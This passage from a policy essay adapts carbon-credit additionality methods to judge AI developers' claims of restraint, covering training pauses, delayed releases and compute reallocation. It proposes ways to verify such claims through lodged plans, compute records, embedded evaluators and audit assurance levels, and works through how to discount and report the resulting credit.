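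Outsiders can check limits like these better than they can check a training pause, because anyone with access to the model can ask for prohibited help and see whether it refuses. The motive is just as uncertain, since a company that sold an unrestricted hacking tool could face lawsuits, and exclusive access can be a valuable product. The limits also apply to customers, so they do not show that OpenAI itself gave up the capability.

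Claims about compute are the vaguest. Zuckerberg says that Meta has committed the "significant majority" of its compute to serving people instead of racing towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He gives no percentage or end date. Meta also earns money by serving people. If it would have used 80% of its compute that way anyway, a promise to use more than half would change nothing.

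OpenAI reported that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. This slows development only if the extra compute would otherwise have gone into development, and OpenAI could instead get it by buying more chips or serving fewer customers.

### Claims by governments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

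A company could have all of these forms of oversight and still train and release whatever it liked. The accord would count as restraint only if they led a company to hold something back. Some of them also existed before the accord, so it did not cause them. OpenAI's board, for example, set up a safety and security committee in 2024.

Governments sometimes promise to limit their own use of AI. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no end date and no provision for inspections. The United States had already said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, so its baseline already included this restraint. China publishes much less about its nuclear command, so outsiders have little basis for a similar comparison. The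 joint statement could still matter if it stops either government from later deciding to give AI that control.

### No common unit

Carbon programmes can add credits from wind farms to credits from forests because every credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The AI claims have no common unit, and most also lack the figures needed for a rough conversion.

| Claim | Stated size or duration | Missing figure |
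|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Two weeks | Share of training affected |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | At least ten days | Size of the run and planned start |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Amount of training lost |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | Planned day in October |
| Anthropic's training environments | Several weeks | Number of environments paused |
| Meta's Muse | Several months | Original launch date |

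Carbon credits are counted in tonnes, but days are a poor equivalent for measuring a pause in AI training. Suppose one developer pauses a run for 14 days, while another pauses all its training for 11 days. The run uses 20% of the first developer's training compute, so pausing it withholds only 2.8 days' worth of that developer's total, against 11 days' worth for the second. But if the first developer has five times as much training compute, it withholds more in absolute terms, equal to 14 days of the second developer's total.

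None of these figures shows how long a model was delayed. The developer may have moved the idle chips to another project, or the paused run may not have been holding up the rest of the work. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from, but the value of a day's delay depends on the model. Delaying a model that can attack well-protected computer systems probably prevents more harm than delaying one that makes better slides.

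### No record of earlier plans

A CDM design document, however unreliable, recorded the developer's claim on a specific date, so outsiders can compare Jangi's forecast with its turbines' later performance.

AI usually has nothing similar. Zuckerberg described the delay to Muse only after the launch, and OpenAI did not give a planned start for its largest run. The press did report the planned month for GPT-6.1 Astra.

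Anthropic publishes part of such a record. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy by the research institute GovAI, describes a public roadmap of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to report whether it meets these goals, though it calls them "no hard commitments". The roadmap could help a reviewer judge whether the company did the safety work it planned. But it lists safety goals, and to judge restraint, the reviewer would also need to know which models Anthropic planned to train and when it planned to release them.

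Asking every developer to publish its plans would also give developers a reason to exaggerate them. A developer that wanted credit for restraint could announce an ambitious schedule and then miss it, just as a forest country gains from a high reference level. Plans made for other reasons, such as chip orders or promises to customers, would be harder to inflate.

### Few cases, and linked ones

Calel and colleagues could estimate a minimum share of non-additional projects because they had data on 1,346 Indian wind farms. The table above has only six claims from three companies, all made within the same few months.

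OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face incident also prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. Pauses at the two companies therefore aren't independent evidence of how developers behave, just as two wind farms built after the same fall in turbine prices wouldn't be.

A reviewer might try to compare developers that paused with others that did not, but public statements do not reliably show which developers paused. Axios reports that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks. A reviewer who had used Anthropic in August as an example of a company that carried on as normal would probably have been wrong.

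### Existing scorecards

Several organisations already assess what developers say about safety. The best-known scorecard is probably the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. A panel of experts reviews evidence on each company and grades it in areas such as risk assessment and information sharing. The winter 2025 *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall grade, a C+, and Alibaba Cloud the lowest, a D−.

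Letter grades give partial marks, but they measure the quality of a company's practices, not what caused them. For example, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. A company that wrote its framework to comply could earn the same grade as one that had published voluntarily years earlier. That may be fine for a customer choosing between the two, since both now have a framework, but the grade doesn't measure effort.

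*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to reviewing specific promises. Starting in 2023, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, including testing models before release and protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

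The scoring also gives partial marks. On the security of model weights, the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies got zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. But a company that protected its weights well and published nothing about it would also get zero. Most companies would want to protect their weights even without a commitment, since a thief could use them to copy an expensive product.

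The score does not separate what the companies did because of the commitments from what they were already doing. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 and published a safety report on it in March 2023, four months before the first companies signed. To estimate the commitments' effect, a researcher would need to score the same companies before they signed, and preferably some similar companies that never signed. None of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of restraint.

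The G7, a group of large advanced economies, relies on self-reporting. Its Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the OECD opened a reporting scheme for it in February 2025. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without grading them.

The common questions make it easier to compare developers' practices, and repeated reports could show how these change over time. But the questions cover only what an organisation does, so the answers don't show what it would have done without the code. The OECD could add a question about plans that a developer had dropped or postponed, and dated answers would begin to fill this gap. Developers would still be reporting on themselves, knowing that readers might give them credit for their answers.

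## Applying explicit discounts to AI restraint

Nobody appears to have proposed an explicit discount for AI restraint that might have happened anyway. Some recent proposals borrow other tools from climate policy. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes giving companies tradable allowances for the computing operations they use to run AI models. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario, Plan A, in which governments sell tradable permits to build computing hardware and robots. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws institutional lessons from the Paris Agreement and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Allowances and permits apply to measured activity, so regulators don't need to know why a company did less than it could have.

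What developers would earn credit for is unsettled. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what *pacing*, the popular term for choosing how fast AI development proceeds, would mean in practice. Anyone who wants to discount claims of restraint therefore has to build a procedure from what carbon programmes and treaty reviewers already do. Such a procedure would suit claims of effort but not questions of compliance.

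### Compliance and effort

Some proposed agreements would forbid certain AI development outright. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that would halt dangerous advances in capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime of this kind, in which states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and monitor chips to verify each other's compliance.

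A state's compliance with such a rule is pass-fail. If the limit is 100 units of compute, a developer that trains a model with 130 has broken the rule, even if it originally wanted to use 200. A developer that stays below the limit only because it can't buy enough chips has complied in full. Motives don't matter because the prohibition is meant to keep certain systems from existing.

Inspectors may still be unsure what happened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some governments may see a strategic benefit in breaking an agreement. If an inspector concludes that there is an 80% chance that a government did so, that figure expresses the inspector's confidence given the evidence, and it doesn't mean the government was 20% compliant.

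Partial credit makes sense for effort beyond what the rules require, such as delaying a model that no rule forbids. Reviewers should report this voluntary effort separately from compliance, because voluntary delays to three other models don't make up for one prohibited run. They should also stop crediting a pause as voluntary once a rule requires it, much as the CENVI model subtracts emission reductions that the law requires.

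### A review in five steps

A developer might suffer a security failure and later claim that it delayed its largest training run by eight weeks because of a safety commitment.

The reviewers first need the claim in a unit they can check. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level, so the ideal unit would be the number of weeks such a system is delayed. But the reviewers would have to decide which systems are above that level, and in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is hard to learn much from a test beyond its specific setting. It is easier to count the weeks for which a named training run was paused.

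Other units are possible. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes pacing rules from the research group AI Futures Project, including minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits measured in *perplexity*, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He concedes that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models more capable.

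Reviewers should choose a unit before they receive any claims. Otherwise a developer could report the full eight weeks even if the paused run used only a small part of the developer's compute.

The second step is to verify the size of the claim. In this case, the logs show that the run stopped a week later and restarted a week earlier than the developer said, so it was paused for six weeks.

The reviewers then estimate the chance that the run would have stood still for those six weeks without the commitment. They look at how long the repairs took, how the developer handled earlier failures, and whether staff or chips were available to continue. On the reading most favourable to the developer, they put the chance at 50%, and on the least favourable at 90%. The credit therefore lies between

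6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.6 weeks and 6 × (1 − 0.5) = 3 weeks.

Fourth, they publish the range of 0.6 to 3 weeks with the eight weeks claimed, the six verified, and their reasons for the 50% and 90% discounts. Readers need all of this because, if the commitment caused either the whole delay or none of it, the true effect is six weeks or zero, and the range describes only the average effect of many similar claims.

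Finally, the developer can reply, as states could under the Kyoto Protocol. It might produce dated records showing that engineers finished the repairs after ten days and that managers kept the run on hold for further safety tests. If this lowers the estimated chance of a forced delay to between 20 and 40%, the credit rises to between 3.6 and 4.8 weeks. A reply could also reduce the credit, for instance if the records show that the managers were waiting for new chips. Hearing the developer before publication makes sense because people may remember the first figure they read.

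With enough evidence, the reviewers can assess each week separately. For example, they might conclude that the failure was certain to force the first two weeks of the delay, 80% likely to force the next two, and 50% likely to force the last two. The credit would then be 0 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.4 weeks. The developer can also see which weeks it needs better evidence for.

### Counting one doubt twice

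The reviewers reduced the claim from eight weeks to six because the run was active for the other two. If the run had been inactive for all eight weeks, but the data centre had lost power for two of them, the size of the claim would still be eight weeks, and the power failure would belong in the estimate of what caused the delay.

A reviewer who removes the weeks that were certainly forced, then applies a discount averaged over the whole delay, counts those weeks twice. Suppose a power failure certainly forced two weeks of an eight-week delay, and there is a 50% chance that a security failure forced the other six. The expected additional delay is three weeks. The average chance of a forced delay over all eight weeks is 62.5%, and applying that discount to the full eight weeks also gives three (8 × 0.375). Applying it to only the six weeks left after removing the first two gives 2.25.

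Weak evidence can cause the same mistake. The range of 50 to 90% is wide because the reviewers don't know much about the developer's motives. If they then halve the credit to 0.3 to 1.5 weeks because the evidence is thin, they count the same uncertainty twice. A foreign government that distrusts the developer might halve the published range again. The reviewers can make this less likely by stating which doubts their range already includes.

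### Plans lodged in advance

A developer could make its claims easier to credit by filing its training and release plans with the reviewers every quarter. If a plan from March has the run continuing through the summer, a stop in July is at least a departure from the plan. The plans would also show when a promise requires no restraint, such as a promise not to start a new large run for six months when the developer needs that long to prepare the run anyway.

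The temptation to inflate such plans also exists in carbon markets. Soezer, Rentería and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Crediting Space*, analyse inflated business-as-usual scenarios in a study of eight countries that host carbon projects. Climate Action Tracker (2025) doubts the additionality of credits from countries whose emission targets are relative to a baseline.

Reviewers could correct for inflated plans by comparing a developer's earlier plans with what happened. If its last ten models came out five weeks late on average, without any claim of restraint, and the next is eight weeks late, only three of those weeks are unusual. A developer that always sets its release dates too early would gain nothing in the long run. It could still gain when it first starts doing this, so reviewers should check whether it had reserved the chips and assigned the staff to meet the new schedule.

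The plans would have to stay confidential, because rivals would want to read them. Antitrust law may be another reason. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US antitrust law could treat coordinated pacing as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Developers that could see each other's schedules might find it harder to show that each had independently decided to wait.

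### Compute records

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on research into new capabilities from 64% to 19%, with most of the difference going to customers. Over six weeks, it would withhold 45% of its compute from that research, equal to about 2.7 weeks of its total compute. The records would also show whether chips from a paused run had moved to another one.

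Records of how a company allocates its compute are much better evidence of how much it shifted than of why. A company may give more compute to its customers because demand has grown, and the disclosure would look the same as if it had done so for safety. Records from several years would help a little, since reviewers could see whether the company had made similar shifts when it wasn't claiming restraint.

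### Embedded evaluators

People who work inside a company have a better chance of learning why it stopped. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, but thinks the agreements' terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

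According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of run that OpenAI put on hold in August. METR might well notice another pause. But the evaluators' task is to assess the models' alignment and OpenAI's safeguards, so someone would have to expand it to include what OpenAI would have done without its commitments.

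The publication rules could also be a problem. Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Much of the evidence about motives would come from such conversations. If an engineer said that the run would have stopped anyway, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak with. Reviewers should give statements from employees chosen this way little more weight than the company's own.

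Anthropic's arrangements raise similar doubts. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The CDM had the same weakness, since project developers generally hired their own auditors.

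### Levels of audit assurance

Reviewers could also rely on audits if they knew how thorough the audits were. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. AVERI is a non-profit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, some of it from current and former employees of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

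| Level | Evidence that would bear on a pause | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Written statements, interviews, a few internal records | Undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs, compute and decision records | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
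| AAL-3, high | Detailed compute accounts, access to any decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-2 audit could confirm that a named run had stopped and that managers had recorded a reason. Below AAL-3, however, an auditor could not expect to detect another major run that the developer had started in secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* described AAL-1 as achievable in January 2026 and projected AAL-2 by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. For now, an auditor can probably check a claim about one run but not a claim that all training has stopped.

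A fixed discount for each level, say 60% for AAL-1 and 30% for AAL-2, would be a misleading haircut, because a thorough audit may find that the delay was forced. If an AAL-3 audit narrows the estimated chance of a forced delay from 50–90% to 85–90%, the developer in the example gets 0.6 to 0.9 weeks instead of 0.6 to 3. Better evidence should narrow the range, but it should reduce the discount only if it supports the developer's claim.

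A developer that expects an unfavorable finding may refuse access. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference if the company has no adequate justification for refusing, and that there be a fair process for disputes. In the example, the reviewers would then use the 90% and credit 0.6 weeks. Unlike Oxfam's method, this would not reward withholding information.

### If everyone doubles their claims

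The reviewers apply the discount to the verified figure rather than the claimed one, so a developer that expects a 50% cut cannot offset it by claiming twice as much. If the developer in the example had claimed 16 weeks, the reviewers would still have verified six from the logs and credited 0.6 to 3 weeks.

Developers may still exaggerate a delay when reviewers can't verify its length, for example when it is measured against a lodged plan. At a crediting rate of 0.5, a developer that honestly reports a six-week delay gets three weeks of credit, while one that claims twelve weeks and isn't caught gets six. If reviewers only correct the exaggerations they find, a developer that is caught still gets three weeks, so it has nothing to lose by exaggerating. If they refuse the whole claim instead, doubling a claim lowers the developer's expected credit once reviewers catch more than half of such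 cases. If developers also lost credit on later claims, a lower detection rate would be enough to deter them.

Refusing a whole claim is harsh if the error was honest, so the reviewers would need to distinguish honest errors from deliberate overstatement. A developer that overstated one delay by a week probably made a mistake, but one whose plans become five weeks more ambitious every time it expects a pause is probably inflating them deliberately.

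### Five developers are too few

Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so we can learn very little about them from group averages. The standard error of an estimated share is √(q(1 − q) ÷ n), where q is the share and n is the number of independent cases. If three in ten cases are additional, the standard error is 0.01 with 2,000 carbon projects but 0.20 with five developers. The usual 95% range is 0.28 to 0.32 for the projects and zero to about 0.7 for the developers.

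Counting decisions instead of developers would give 50 cases if each of the five developers made ten decisions about pauses. But decisions at the same company resemble each other. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the 50 cases would contain about as much information as nine independent ones, and the standard error would still be 0.15. There may also be no earlier cases to count. Axios suggested that OpenAI's slowing of Astra in August could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slow one of its own models because of cyber risks.

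Even a large sample would not show which of the earlier pauses were additional, and AI does not yet have an equivalent of the unsubsidised wind farms that helped researchers in India.

Errors are also less likely to cancel out. If five developers each have a verified delay of six weeks and a 30% chance that it was additional, the reviewers credit each with 1.8 weeks, for a total of nine. Even if the five cases are independent, there is a 17% chance that none of the delays was additional and all nine weeks were credited in error.

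The reviewers therefore have to rely on evidence about each decision, such as lodged plans and minutes, and admit that their figure of 50 to 90% is a judgment. They can at least test their judgment on outcomes that can be observed later, such as how long a repair takes or whether a model is released by a certain date. If events that a reviewer gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, that is some reason to trust the reviewer's other estimates, although someone who is good at predicting repairs may be bad at guessing motives.

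### When partial restraint achieves nothing

Half a tonne of avoided emissions does about half as much good as a whole tonne, but restraint in AI may not work like this. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that if one company pauses while the others continue, it could lose years of work and leave the world no safer.

If one developer would reach a dangerous level of capability two weeks before another, a six-week delay by the leader postpones the first dangerous system by only two weeks, and a six-week delay by the follower doesn't postpone it at all. The postponement equals the leader's delay or its lead, whichever is smaller. A whole country can have a longer lead than any one company in it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. If all its developers paused for six weeks, the first dangerous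 system would arrive a full six weeks later, provided the rival country didn't speed up.

The value of a week of restraint also changes over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that a pause becomes easier to break as compute keeps growing. In one of its examples, a follower that is still six months behind could secretly catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. So reviewers shouldn't add up weeks of restraint from different years the way they would add up tonnes of carbon.

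Thresholds also make the average credit misleading. If a safety fix takes six weeks to develop, a certain three-week delay is too short, while a 50% chance of a six-week delay gives a 50% chance of having the fix in time. Both would count as three weeks of credit. This is another reason to publish the verified size and the probability as well as their product.

Where people can identify a dangerous threshold, a prohibition is the better tool, and reviewers should not give partial credit. In other cases, reviewers could report effort and effect separately. For example, they could say that a developer held back for six weeks and that this probably delayed the first system of its kind by two weeks. Even a long delay may need further policies to follow it. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping research into new capabilities at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*,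 a very rapid self-reinforcing advance in AI, by a year. They think this would "most likely" be insufficient by itself and want governments to use the year to set up more durable policies.

Restraint also has effects beyond the direct delay. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the usual case against pausing alone ignores many possible effects. A pause might, for example, convince governments that the danger is real. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing can both be stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Reliable evidence that a rival is holding back could then help tip a firm towards pacing. But nobody knows how many weeks of credit to give such an effect, so the reviewers should describe it in words and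 leave it out of the figure.

### When governments take offence

A government that announces an eight-week pause and is credited with 0.6 to 3 weeks may think the reviewers are calling it a liar. It could then stop cooperating, and the reviewers would lose access to the records they need.

The estimate of motive causes most of the offence. A government can accept that its pause lasted six weeks instead of eight, since the length can be checked in logs, but it will find it much harder to accept a 90% chance that its safety promise made no difference. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies, which would go a long way towards verifying the size of a pause. To judge why the pause happened, reviewers would also need to know what the country's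 leaders discussed, which neither government is likely to reveal.

States might tolerate the estimate if they had agreed on the method in advance, as with Kyoto's adjustments. The reviewers could also phrase it as a statement about the evidence, such as "the published records leave a 50 to 90% chance that the pause would have happened anyway." If states still objected, an international body could verify the pause's length and leave the question of cause to independent researchers. The body would then have to tell readers clearly that it had not examined the cause, or they would assume that a verified six-week pause had earned six weeks of credit.

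None of this guarantees acceptance. Starting with companies is probably more realistic, because a company that wants to reassure investors or regulators has a reason to submit to review even if it dislikes the result.

### Credit that permits nothing

Credit for AI restraint need not work like an offset, which limits the harm from over-crediting. In *Towards a Net Zero Aligned Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism*, Johnstone, Pelz and Kuci (2025) explain that buyers in the Paris Agreement's new market can claim credits as a contribution to climate action instead of counting them towards their own targets. Credit for restraint can work the same way. Reviewers who credit a forced delay mislead their readers, but they don't give anyone permission to train for longer.

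That would change if developers could trade the credit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes existing pollution programmes in which companies that exceed a baseline have to buy credits from others. In a similar market for training time, a developer could sell six weeks of delay to a rival, which could then train for six more weeks. If the seller would have delayed anyway, the sale would add six weeks of training. The same would happen if a developer could save the credit and use it to skip its next pause. A scheme for AI restraint should forbid both trading and saving. Such a scheme can't stop a government from demanding less of a developer with a good record, which is another reason not to overstate the credit.

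### A grade, a range or a single number

The reviewers in the example could report their finding in several ways.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 1.8 weeks credited | Hides how uncertain the estimate is |
| Range | 0.6 to 3 weeks credited | Readers may quote only one end |
| Verbal grade | "Weakly supported" | Readers may disagree about what it means |
| Separate findings | Six weeks verified, 50 to 90% chance it was forced | Harder to compare between developers |

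A single number is appealing partly because it is the easiest to rank. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gave companies scores from 13.3% to 83.3%, which readers can compare directly. But the 1.8 weeks in the example is only the midpoint of the range, and the evidence doesn't make it more likely than one week or 2.5 weeks.

A verbal grade avoids this false precision, and governments may find "weakly supported" less insulting than 0.6 weeks. It also suits cases where reviewers know too little to defend any number. But grades reflect new evidence poorly. If the developer's reply narrowed the chance of a forced delay from 50–90% to 60–80%, the range would shrink to 1.2–2.4 weeks, but the grade would probably stay the same. Near the boundary between two grades, trivial evidence could change the result, as it can in a pass-fail test. Grades also make it harder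 to see whether two reviewers disagree about the facts or only about what "weakly" means.

A published range lets others check the calculation and replace the 50% or the 90% with their own estimate. The developer will still advertise "up to three weeks", and its critics will say it earned barely half a week. The reviewers can limit this by putting the separate findings first, such as "The run stopped for six weeks, and we think it more likely than not that it would have stopped anyway." The range can follow for readers who need a figure. If the evidence doesn't narrow that chance at all, the range would be zero to six weeks, and the reviewers should say that they verified the delay but could not determine its cause.
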